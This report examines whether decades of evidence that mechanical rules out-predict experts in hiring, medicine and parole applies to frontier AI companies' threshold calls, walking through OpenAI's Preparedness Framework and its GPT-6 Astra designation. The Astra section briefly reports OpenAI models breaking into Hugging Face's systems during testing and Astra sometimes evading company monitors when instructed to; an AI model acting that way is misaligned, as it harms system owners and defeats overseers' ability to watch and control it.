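# Whether the evidence for mechanical decision rules transfers to frontier AI risk-threshold calls

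## What a mechanical rule is and what an AI threshold call involves

A mechanical decision rule is a procedure, fixed in advance, that always turns the same inputs into the same conclusion, whoever applies it. For decades, psychologists have compared such rules with experts judging the same cases, mostly in hiring, medicine and law. The rules have usually predicted outcomes at least as well as the experts. Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable AI systems, now face a decision that looks similar. Before releasing a new model, they have to judge whether it can do something dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and whether it therefore needs stronger protection or a delay. Some people argue that rules fixed in advance should settle these decisions too. How well the older evidence supports that view depends on what the two kinds of decision have in common.

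### Measuring, combining and acting

Decisions of this sort involve measuring the inputs, combining them into one conclusion, and acting on it. Research on mechanical rules has mostly tested the second step. Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) stress in *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* that rules and expert judgment differ in how they combine information, not in what kind they use. An interviewer's subjective impression can enter a formula if the interviewer expresses it as a number. Experts still choose which information to collect, but the formula combines it.

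Their stock example is the Apgar score, a quick check on newborn babies. A midwife or doctor rates heart rate, respiration, reflexes, muscle tone and colour at 0, 1 or 2 each and adds the five ratings. A baby with a 2 for heart rate and a 1 for everything else scores 6, whoever does the adding. But the ratings are still human observations. Two midwives may disagree about the same baby's muscle tone, and adding up the ratings does not remove that unwanted variation, which researchers call noise. The ward also needs a further rule to determine what happens after a given score, such as calling a specialist to the room for any total under 7, and it could easily use the score without such a rule.

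A doctor uses holistic judgment when she looks the same baby over, combines the signs in her head without a fixed formula, and concludes that it is struggling. The older literature calls this "clinical" judgment. Meijer and colleagues count a judgment as holistic even when the expert can give detailed reasons for it. Structured judgment lies between holistic judgment and a mechanical rule. The doctor rates the five signs separately and in a set order, writes the ratings down, and only then forms an overall view, which may differ from the conclusion she would reach by adding up the ratings.

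Mixtures of mechanical rules and human judgment are common, and one of them matters for AI. The tutorial's main illustration is a job selection in which each candidate has four scores on a scale of 1 to 5: a cognitive test, a conscientiousness scale, a questionnaire on personal history and a structured interview. With equal weights, a candidate with 4, 5, 3 and 3 gets 15. If experts decide beforehand to count the test and the interview double, the same candidate gets 22. Among the five invented candidates, the winner is the same under both schemes, but third and fourth swap places. Both schemes are mechanical because the experts choose the weights before applying them to anyone. Another variant adds the assessor's holistic rating to the sum as one more number. In the last variant, the assessor sees the total and may then change it. Such a change is an override, a human decision to depart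 from the rule in a particular case. Meijer and colleagues expect assessors to like this last variant better than a pure rule but to predict less accurately with it.

### What the threshold measures

A threshold call is the decision that an AI model has or has not crossed a stated limit, together with what follows from that decision. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of limit.

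A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries routinely use such limits. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A capability threshold is a level of model ability beyond which a company considers stronger safeguards necessary. A compute threshold is set by the number of computing operations used in training. The EU's AI Act, for example, classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk.

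The compute threshold is as mechanical as an Apgar total, because anyone with the count can compare it with the threshold. But compute is a poor proxy for danger, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models for closer study. Risk thresholds measure what people actually care about, but estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. They also advise against making a risk threshold the sole basis of a strict decision rule while the estimates are this unreliable.

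### The anatomy of a threshold call

Company policies of this kind rest on what a 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer calls if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, the company must have protective measures Y in place, and it will delay the model if they are not ready. By then, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published fairly detailed frameworks along these lines. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the sequence most fully, in about six steps.

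An AI threshold call starts with a threat model, an account of how a model could lead to severe harm. In the primer's example, a model takes the place of an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, so that many more people could make such weapons. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks an area closely only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement currently qualify.

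Next, the company defines the threshold in words. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, measured against the tools available in 2021. This definition is based on uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's success at a harmful task compared with other available help. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention" or plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal".

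Even careful readers can interpret wording of this kind differently. In the public log of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) describes a threshold for models that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers could not tell whether this meant doubling the pace of AI capability growth or doubling researchers' productivity. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of capability growth.

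OpenAI then runs automated evaluations on every model the framework covers. Each evaluation has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached the capability. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the strongest settings and tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get from it. Even so, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability. More expensive "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts, can check the automated results.

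OpenAI's determination "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests were, so a score above the line is not decisive. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more research. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

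If the model has crossed the threshold, the company needs safeguards, meaning measures against misuse, theft or loss of control of the model. OpenAI's standard is that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but its framework does not quantify "sufficiently". AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised this omission, arguing that without a stated level of assurance the document "isn't much of a commitment". The company's last step is to decide whether to release the model.

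| Step in OpenAI's framework | Fixed in advance | Left to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Criteria for tracking an area; the bar for severe harm | Which routes to harm are plausible |
| Threshold wording | The published text for High and Critical | What "meaningful", "many" or "hardened" means for this model |
| Tests | Automated evaluations and their indicative scores | Whether to test further; how far to trust a result |
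| Crossed or not | The panel and the findings open to it | The finding |
| Safeguards | The kind of safeguard each level requires | Whether the safeguards suffice |
| Release | Who has the last word | Whether to release, and how much remaining risk to accept |

Of the three stages of a decision, OpenAI has fixed much of the measuring and the general type of action that follows, but it leaves the combining almost entirely to people. The older research found its advantage for rules in the combining stage. In this report's terms, the whole procedure is structured judgment. It resembles the hiring variant in which assessors see a score and may depart from it, except that OpenAI's reviewers receive a report on many tests and no total score.

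The people who combine the evidence work for the company. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and can act without them, though a safety committee of the board can review decisions and the board can reverse them. Anthropic also makes its own determinations. It rewrote its whole risk policy in February 2026, and since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from management, has been able to request outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the company's choice of reviewers. At OpenAI, staff from four outside organisations became "embedded assessors" in November 2026, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The announced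 purpose is to give the public a clearer view of how OpenAI manages risk, but several researchers complained that the assessors' access is narrow.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of its model GPT-6 Astra illustrates these steps. OpenAI (2026) had confirmed in May that its Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) was still the basis of its approach to the most serious risks. No OpenAI model had yet reached the Critical level in any area.

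On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert assessments. The framework does not list "cannot rule out" among the advisory group's findings, but it does commit OpenAI to begin work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold. OpenAI acted on the provisional finding at once, pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extending monitoring to all uses in which the model acts as an agent.

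In July, a different set of OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives both developments as reasons for a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI also said it would revise the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of that document dated back to 2023, and models were now approaching or reaching levels that its writers had only imagined.

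The formal designation followed on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks from known software flaws. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI assembled 20 more recent ones. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI wrote that, "all together", the investigation led it to conclude that Astra met the threshold.

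That conclusion may well be right, but no rule produced it. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and the company described successes against a browser and an operating system. Someone had to judge that these were enough to represent the rest. The announcement includes no score that would have decided the question.

OpenAI also had to use judgment about safeguards. If a model is Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In practice, OpenAI paused some work, continued other work under tighter controls, and defined new requirements as it went. OpenAI itself had to decide whether those requirements met the standard in the halt clause. It concluded that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. As part of its evidence, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed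 to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, with restrictions. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that users could have Astra review code for security but not create exploits, and that vetted users would get more access later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope but harder to monitor. When testers instructed it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI had no formula for comparing these results, so its leadership had to weigh them.

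A hiring panel also weighs conflicting evidence, and a simple sum often works at least as well as the panel's judgment. But threshold calls differ from the decisions in the older research in five ways. A company makes only a few of them, while a personnel office or a hospital sees the same kind of case repeatedly. Each call concerns a model with abilities that no earlier model had. The company seldom gets outcome feedback, which is later information that shows whether a decision was right. The tests that supply the inputs are new, and nobody has firmly established how their scores relate to harm in the world. The company that judges the model also stands to gain from releasing it.

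## The evidence from hiring, medicine and law

Comparing rules with experts became its own research subject in 1954, when the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Some psychologists at the time believed that only a trained clinician could predict how a particular patient would behave, while others trusted formulas built from the records of earlier patients. Grove (2005), in *Clinical versus statistical prediction*, credits Meehl with making this dispute central to applied psychology and with answering critics who thought there was no real problem to study.

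Meehl practised psychotherapy himself, and in a later presidential address he said he thought clinicians had powers that were almost impossible to duplicate, because they are human beings like their clients. But he did not expect those powers to help with plain prediction. About 20 studies could test this at the time. Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the rule did at least as well as the clinicians in every one, after a correction turned one result into a tie.

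Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* describes one of these early studies, in which Theodore Sarbin compared counsellors' predictions of 162 university freshmen's grades with those of an equation that had only two variables. The counsellors could also draw on interviews, personality tests and tests of vocational interest. Sarbin measured success by correlation, which is 0 if predictions have no linear relation to the outcomes and 1 if they follow them perfectly. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) lists his results for two groups of students. In one group, the correlation was .70 for the equation and .69 for the counsellors. In the other, it was .45 for the equation and .35 for the counsellors. Later studies typically found similar results, ranging from a near-tie to a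 moderate advantage for the rule.

For a fair comparison, Meehl also required that the experts and the formula have exactly the same data, and that researchers not credit the formula with accuracy it owes to chance. A formula fitted to one year's students also fits chance patterns in that year's data, so it looks more accurate on those students than it will be on the next intake. Researchers therefore test the formula on new cases, use weights chosen beforehand, or adjust its measured accuracy downward.

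### From 20 studies to 136

In 1986, when there were about 90 studies comparing rules with clinicians, Meehl wrote that hardly half a dozen showed even a weak tendency in favour of the clinician. He published an article on the subject with Robyn Dawes and David Faust in *Science* in 1989. In *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) counted nearly 140 studies and listed ten areas in which rules had done better, including academic success, business bankruptcy, heart attacks, parole violation, psychiatric diagnosis and violence.

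In a study of bank lending, loan officers used financial information on 60 firms to predict which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. They were right 74% of the time, and a statistical method was right 82% of the time.

In another study, pathologists examined biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then untreatable. They rated each slide on nine features they considered relevant and then rated overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the nine feature ratings modestly predicted survival. So the pathologists had seen useful information in the slides but lost it when they combined the features into an overall rating.

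Dawes studied admissions to the graduate psychology programme at the University of Oregon. Simple statistical methods, some using only one variable such as college grades, predicted students' success better than the admissions committee did, although the committee had more information. A cut-off based on such a method would have removed 55% of the applicants whom the committee rejected, without removing anyone it accepted. Before the department adopted this screen, Dawes tried it for another year. He told his colleagues that they would see only applicants who had passed, but he secretly included some who had failed and seemed to have other strengths. Nobody noticed, and nobody rated any of these applicants highly enough to give them a chance of admission. The trial showed that the screen agreed with the committee about weak applicants, but did not test whether the committee was right about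 them.

Examples can be chosen to favour one side. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) addressed this problem in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. They collected 136 studies of human health and behaviour that compared experts and rules on the same kind of prediction. They converted the results into a common measure of the difference, because some studies reported the percentage of correct predictions and others reported correlations. They counted a difference as substantial if it was about as large as the gap between a clinician who is right in 50% of cases and a rule that is right in 60%.

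On average the rules were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. Roughly half were ties. In Grove and Meehl's tally, published four years earlier, the rule did better in 64 studies, the clinician did better in 8, and the two were about equal in 64. Neither the clinicians' experience nor the type of task changed the general pattern, but clinicians did relatively worse when the data included interviews.

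The rule's average advantage is thus about equal to the smallest difference that counted as a win. That is enough to matter to an institution that handles thousands of cases, and the differences favor the rule remarkably consistently. But ties were about as common in these studies as clear wins for the rule.

When a formula and an expert are equally accurate, which one to prefer depends on the setting. Dawes and colleagues point out that formulas are much cheaper than clinicians, so a clinic or personnel office would have reason to prefer the formula. An AI company makes few threshold calls, and each has large consequences, so the cost of a few weeks of expert time hardly matters. If rules and experts were equally accurate there, the case for rules would need a different basis, such as making the decision harder to skew toward a preferred outcome.

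### Hiring and university admissions

In this literature, rules show their largest advantage over experts in hiring. Kuncel and colleagues gathered 25 samples from 17 studies in which experts and a rule had predicted the same results at work or university. They matched the information available to each as closely as they could and excluded comparisons in which the rule had information the experts lacked. In many cases the experts had more information, and they also knew the jobs and organisations in question.

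In 24 of the 25 samples, the rule's correlation with the outcome was higher before any adjustment for chance. The exception was a group of 38 graduate students, for whom faculty ratings reached .74 and the formula .54. The pooled results vary a good deal with the outcome:

| Outcome predicted | Samples | Experts | Rule | Rule, stricter adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | .28 | .44 | .40 |
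| Advancement at work | 5 | .36 | .42 | .36 |
| Results in job training | 2 | .16 | .31 | .31 |
| University grades | 6 | .48 | .58 | .56 |
| Other academic results | 3 | .46 | .47 | .46 |

The two columns for the rule differ in how they adjust for chance. The first estimates how well a formula would do if its users knew the best weights for the whole population. The second, which is stricter, estimates how well weights taken from one sample would do on the next set of applicants. An employer who keeps refining the formula with new data should end up somewhere between the two. With the stricter adjustment, the rule's advantage disappears for advancement and for the mixed group of other academic results, which includes faculty evaluations, examinations and degree completion.

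Kuncel and colleagues' best-known claim is that rules improve the prediction of job performance by "more than 50%". This compares correlations with job performance, where the rules' .44 is 57% larger than the experts' .28. With the stricter figure of .40 for rules, the improvement is 43%. The claim does not mean that an employer who adopts a rule makes 50% more good hires. For an employer who hires 30% of applicants, the researchers calculate that having experts rather than a rule combine the tests and interviews loses about a quarter of what the selection system adds to the rate of acceptable hires. If using a rule would raise that rate by 20 percentage points, using experts would raise it by about 15. Even a correlation of .44 accounts for only about 19% of the variation in job performance, compared with 8% for the experts' .28.

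The samples date from 1943 to 2003 and most are small, with fewer than 300 people in all but three. Experts judged only 161 of the students included in the figure for other academic results. One of the job performance comparisons uses averages from two different meta-analyses, so the experts and the rule may not have used the same information. Still, the peculiarities of a few samples are unlikely to explain a result of 24 out of 25.

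A later dispute concerns how well hiring methods predict job performance. Employers can observe the performance only of people they hired, most of whom had good scores. The correlation between score and performance is lower in this narrow range than it would be among all applicants, so researchers had long adjusted it upward. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that many of these adjustments had been far too large. Their revision lowered the estimated correlation for cognitive ability tests from .51 to .31, and structured interviews became the top-ranked method, at .42.

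This criticism mostly does not affect the comparison between rules and experts. Kuncel and colleagues lacked the data to make the disputed adjustment, so their .44 and .28 do not depend on it. They did suggest that the true gap was wider than the one they measured, partly because the adjustment would have increased it, and that suggestion now looks weaker. The episode also shows that a rule fixed in advance can have the wrong weights even when they come from the best available research. For decades, an employer who followed that research would have given cognitive tests more weight than the newer estimates support, and could not have detected the error from the rule itself. The damage would probably have been small, since moderate changes in the weights have little effect on a weighted sum's predictions.

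### Parole and bail

Parole decisions are closer to AI threshold calls in one respect, because an official has to decide whether to release something that may be dangerous. Dawes and colleagues describe a study of Pennsylvania's parole system by John Carroll and others. An interviewer who had reports from prison staff and a case analyst rated each prisoner's prospects and risk on four- or five-point scales and made a recommendation. Between October 1977 and May 1978, the parole board made final decisions in 743 cases. It followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one and granted parole in 84.7%.

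Within a year about a quarter of the parolees had failed, for example by absconding, breaking the terms of parole or committing a crime. The interviewers' ratings barely predicted failure, and none correlated with any measure of it by more than .06. A model with three variables (type of offence, number of convictions, and breaches of prison rules in the last year) reached .22. The interviewers did better at judging how serious new crimes would be. Among parolees convicted of a new offence, their ratings of assaultive potential correlated .27 with its seriousness, but a yes-or-no record of past heroin use correlated .45.

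The rule predicted better than expert judgment, but a correlation of .22 is weak and accounts for only about 5% of the variation in outcomes. Dawes and colleagues themselves call the model's predictive power very modest, and note that recorded crimes are only a small part of those that parolees commit. Showing that a rule outperforms an expert does little to show that the rule is good enough to rely on.

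The data also don't show how the prisoners the board kept in prison would have behaved if released. The interviewers may have been good at spotting the worst risks, who then never had the chance to fail. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but object that critics have to invent a new explanation of this kind for each unwelcome result, without data to support it.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) found a way to reduce this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They studied several hundred thousand bail decisions made in New York City between 2008 and 2013. In these decisions, a judge determines whether an arrested defendant may go home until the trial. Under New York law, the judge is supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court. They trained an algorithm to predict that risk from the current charge, the criminal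 record and the defendant's age.

Their solution relies on some judges being stricter than others and on the court assigning cases to them roughly at random. Lenient judges release many defendants, so those defendants' outcomes are known. The researchers started with this group and had the algorithm choose more people to jail, riskiest first, until the total share jailed matched a stricter judge's. They then compared failures among the people still free with failures among those the stricter judge had released. The algorithm's choices led to fewer failures.

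In a simulation of the whole system, the algorithm could reduce failures by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without more failures. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%. The scale of the data and the treatment of missing outcomes make this much stronger evidence than the parole study, but no court acted on the algorithm's predictions. Someone also has to choose between the two improvements by setting a cut-off in the ranking of defendants, and that choice depends on how the city weighs missed court dates against time in jail.

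### Doctors and diagnostic rules

The choice of cut-off matters even more in medicine, where the results are also the least favourable to rules. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covered 31 studies of 13 conditions, including blood clots, fractures, appendicitis and pneumonia. A typical rule gives points for symptoms and test results and classes the patient as having or not having the disease. The review included only studies that compared a rule with doctors' judgement in a different group of patients from the one used to build the rule. The rule and the doctors were applied to the same patients, and their diagnoses were checked against a definitive test.

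Sanders and colleagues compared doctors and rules on two measures rather than a single accuracy figure. They counted how many patients each method classed as free of the disease, who could then avoid further tests, and how many of those patients actually had it. A missed blood clot in the lung can kill, while a false alarm usually leads to an extra scan, so a doctor may sensibly accept many false alarms to avoid one miss. No rule beat the doctors on both measures in any of the 46 comparisons.

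In 41 of the review's comparisons, doctors had used their judgment without seeing the rule's result. In 7 of these, the rule missed about as many cases as the doctors and raised fewer false alarms. In 16, the two methods were about equal on both measures. In 14, the rule was worse on at least one measure and better on neither. In the remaining 4, the rule had fewer misses but more false alarms, or the reverse. On this evidence, a hospital that replaced its doctors' judgment with a published rule would risk less accurate diagnoses.

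Sanders and colleagues judged the risk of bias high or unclear on at least two counts in 27 of the 31 studies. Some faults favour the rules, because researchers often worked out the rule's result afterwards and may already have known the diagnosis. Others may favour the doctors. In several studies of sore throats and ankle injuries, doctors probably knew that every patient would get a swab or an X-ray anyway, so they may have been readier than usual to say that nothing was wrong. "About equal" here means that a statistical test found no difference, but a small study can miss a real one.

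Part of the conflict with the older reviews arises because the doctors had usually examined the patients, whereas the rule had only the few items it was designed to use. Dawes and colleagues had already noticed that medical studies supplied most of the exceptions to the general pattern. In one, a specialist who had examined intensive-care patients in person predicted their outcomes better than a scoring system called APACHE-II. A later version, APACHE-III, predicted survival better than such judgments. Dawes and colleagues concluded that when a doctor with more information outperforms a rule, the result is ambiguous, because a rule with the same information might have done better. They found that the rule did at least as well as the doctor when both had identical data.

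That is a good defence of rules as a way of combining information, but it is less helpful to someone who has to decide today whether to trust a particular rule, because they have the existing rule and not the better one that researchers might build later. Reviewers at an AI company are in the doctors' position. They can read transcripts, notice that a test was broken, or see a model solve a problem in a way the test's designers did not foresee. A rule based on benchmark scores would leave all of this out unless someone had already turned it into a number.

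Sanders and colleagues attribute most of the remaining differences to doctors and rules using different cut-offs between "ill" and "not ill". The right cut-off depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. For an AI company, a miss would be releasing a dangerous model with weak safeguards, and a false alarm would be holding back a harmless one. The company cannot learn from studies of diagnostic accuracy how many false alarms it should accept to avoid one miss.

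### Stages, outcomes, cases and incentives

These studies tested how to combine measurements into a judgment, the stage that OpenAI leaves mostly to people. They don't help with deciding what to test or whether a test is sound, because people did most of the measuring for both the formulas and the human judges. For example, the pathologists rated the slides that the formula then used. Few studies tested the action that followed the judgment. The Oregon department used its screen on real applicants, but no one used the parole model or the bail algorithm to decide real cases.

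The outcomes in these studies could be recorded for each case within months or a few years, such as a grade, a bankruptcy, a death or a missed court date. Some were human opinions, such as supervisors' ratings of job performance. The outcomes were also fairly common, with a quarter of the parolees failing and half of the firms going bankrupt. None of these studies tested how well experts or rules predict an event as rare and as large as the harms that AI companies try to prevent.

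A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts. Dawes and colleagues mention a study in which clinicians predicted which patients on a psychiatric ward would become violent. If staff took precautions with the patients who seemed dangerous, some correct predictions would have looked like errors. Similarly, a company's correct judgment that a model was dangerous would look like an error if the company added safeguards and then saw no harm.

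All the results are averages over many similar cases. The smallest sample in the hiring and admissions review had 30 students, and the bail study had hundreds of thousands of defendants. A rule can often be wrong and still do better than the experts on average. These averages don't show whether the rule or the experts will be right in a particular case, and an AI company may face only one case of a certain kind.

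Researchers also studied prediction problems for which records existed, rather than a random sample of all problems, and some critics therefore reject any general conclusion. Dawes and colleagues reply that exceptions may exist, but that people have searched for them and found very few. This is a strong reply to a personnel manager who believes that his firm is special, because researchers have tested many similar firms. It is weaker for a threshold call, because none of these studies examined anything close to one.

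The incentives in these studies also differed from those in AI risk-threshold calls. Most of the experts were professionals doing their ordinary work, or people making predictions for researchers, with no obvious reason to prefer one answer. Officials who release prisoners may be an exception, since they can expect blame if someone they release commits a notorious crime.

Neumann, Hengeveld and colleagues (2021) report in *Education Increases Decision-Rule Use* that in earlier experiments, paying people for accuracy made them less accurate when a decision rule was available, because they tried harder and departed from the rule more often. In their own experiment, 171 participants, mostly students, predicted people's performance with a rule at hand. Payment slightly increased their use of the rule. A short video on why rules work also increased it and improved accuracy at first, but the improvement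 was gone a month later.

Anyone paid for a prediction in these experiments was paid for being right. An AI company, by contrast, gains from one particular answer. Most evidence on how such a stake affects expert judgment comes from other studies, of experts hired by one side in a court case.

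## Why rules beat judges, and the argument for transfer

A mechanical rule can beat an expert because it weighs the inputs the same way every time and leaves out information that would only distract. Its weights may also suit the task better than the expert's, especially if researchers have fitted them to past outcomes. An employer who hires hundreds of people a year can have all of these advantages, but a company making an AI threshold call may have only some.

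### Consistency

Psychologists separate these causes with the lens model, which goes back to Egon Brunswik. The Brunswik Society (2025) describes it as having two symmetrical sides, the environment and the judge. The judge cannot see the outcome, such as how well a job candidate will perform, and has to infer it from inputs such as test scores. Researchers model the environment with the weighted sum of the inputs that best predicts the outcome, and the judge with the weighted sum that best reproduces the judge's predictions.

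Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, use an equation from 1964 that connects the two sides:

*r* = *G* × *Rₑ* × *Rₛ* + *C* × √[(1 − *Rₑ*²)(1 − *Rₛ*²)]

Here *r* is the judge's validity, meaning the correlation between the judge's predictions and the outcomes. The other terms are correlations too:

- *Rₑ*, the predictability of the outcome, compares the outcomes with the weighted sum that best predicts them.
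- *Rₛ*, the judge's consistency, compares the judge's predictions with the weighted sum that best reproduces them.
- *G*, the match between judge and environment, compares the two weighted sums with each other.
- *C* compares what the two sums leave unexplained. It is above 0 if the judge picks up something useful that the sums miss, such as an input the researchers did not record or a telling combination of inputs.

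Suppose that a psychologist predicts the performance of job candidates and has none of the skill that *C* measures, so *C* is 0. If predictability is .6, the match is .9 and consistency is .7, her validity is .9 × .6 × .7, or about .38. The weighted sum that best reproduces her predictions, which researchers call a model of the judge, applies her own weights with perfect consistency, so its validity is .9 × .6, or .54. The best possible weights would raise this only to .60. Most of her shortfall therefore comes from applying her weights inconsistently, and the rest from having the wrong weights. To do as well as her own model, she would need a *C* of about .28.

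"Consistency" is a slightly misleading name for *Rₛ*, because a judge who reliably combines the inputs in a complicated way also gets a low *Rₛ*. No weighted sum reproduces such judgments well. If the complicated method works, its benefit appears in *C*.

In practice, models of judges often predict better than the judges. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinical psychologists judged from personality-test profiles whether patients were neurotic or psychotic. In 26 of the 29 cases, the model of the psychologist did better than the psychologist. In another study, psychology students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' grades from ten measures, and every judge's model outperformed the judge.

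Dawes knew of one published exception, the study of bank loan officers. The models of the officers were right 72% of the time, and the officers were right 74% of the time. Many of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions, so Goldberg rescaled them and reanalysed the data. After the rescaling, 72% of the models did better than the officers. So a researcher's choice about how to scale the inputs reversed the result.

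Karelaia and Hogarth pooled studies of 259 tasks from 78 papers, averaging 19 judges per task and 88 judgments per judge. (The journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks from 86 papers.) On average, the judges' predictions correlated .55 with the outcomes, and the models of the judges would have reached .64. The judges' weights matched the environment fairly well, at .81, and their consistency was .80. *C* averaged only .05.

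Many of those tasks were laboratory exercises, as were some in Colin Camerer's 1981 review, which also found that models of judges work well across different kinds of task. In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) analysed only more realistic tasks, 52 in total, and excluded studies in which judges received feedback. The model did better than the judges in 42 of the tasks, but the average gain in correlation was only .07. The gain was .12 for novices and .03 for experts, and the confidence interval for experts ran from −.07 to .10, so their true gain could be zero. Correcting for measurement error and similar flaws raised the overall estimate to .23 in a smaller set of studies, but an organisation that has to decide now has to work with the flawed measurements.

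The lens model equation suggests why experts gain so little. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, experts averaged .83 for consistency and .17 for *C*, compared with .79 and .03 for novices. With the experts' averages for the match (.68) and predictability (.74) also included, the equation gives about .48 for the expert and .50 for the expert's model. The calculation is rough because it puts averages from many tasks into one equation, but it agrees with the small gain that Kaufmann and Wittmann measured.

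Several features of AI threshold calls also point to a small gain. Karelaia and Hogarth found that models of judges add less when the judges are experienced, when the inputs overlap, and when the judges have to find or interpret the inputs themselves. In tasks with more than three inputs, judges reached .62 when they had to work out the inputs and .46 when the experimenter supplied them. Reviewers at an AI company are specialists who read transcripts and reports on overlapping tests. But models of judges add more when the judges have no opportunity to learn the task, and reviewers at AI companies have little opportunity to learn theirs.

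Consistency does not require data on past outcomes. It can also help in a single decision, because a different group of reviewers, or the same group a week later, might reach a different conclusion from the same evidence. But a statistical model of the reviewers would require dozens of their judgments on similar cases, so a company that has made only a few threshold calls would instead have to write down how much weight to give each piece of evidence.

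Consistency improves predictions only if the inputs are valid. If predictability in the example were .1 rather than .6, the psychologist's validity would be .06 and her model's .09, a gain of only .03. If she weighed the inputs in the wrong direction, more consistency would make her predictions worse.

### Choosing weights without fitting them

The psychologist in the example would gain little from perfect weights, and Dawes argued that this is generally true. In his study of admissions at Oregon, he used an admission test, college grades and the selectivity of each student's college to predict how the faculty would later rate 111 students. When he fitted weights to half the students and tested them on the rest, the predictions correlated .38 with the faculty ratings, compared with .48 when he put the inputs on a common scale and weighted them equally. The admissions committee's own ratings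 correlated .19 with the later faculty ratings, but he could make that comparison for only 23 of the students.

Dawes also reports a test of an even simpler rule, which predicts a couple's happiness from how often they make love minus how often they argue. Only two of the 30 couples who described themselves as happy argued more often than they made love, while all 12 unhappy couples did. In a second group of 27 people, the difference correlated .40 with happiness, although neither count alone was a statistically significant predictor.

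The exact weights in a rule matter little as long as their signs are right, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose that two tests correlate .5 with each other and have the same spread of scores. One employer adds the two scores, and another counts the first score twice. Their totals correlate .98, so they will rank candidates almost identically. But if a third employer mistakenly subtracts the second score, that total has no correlation with the first employer's total.

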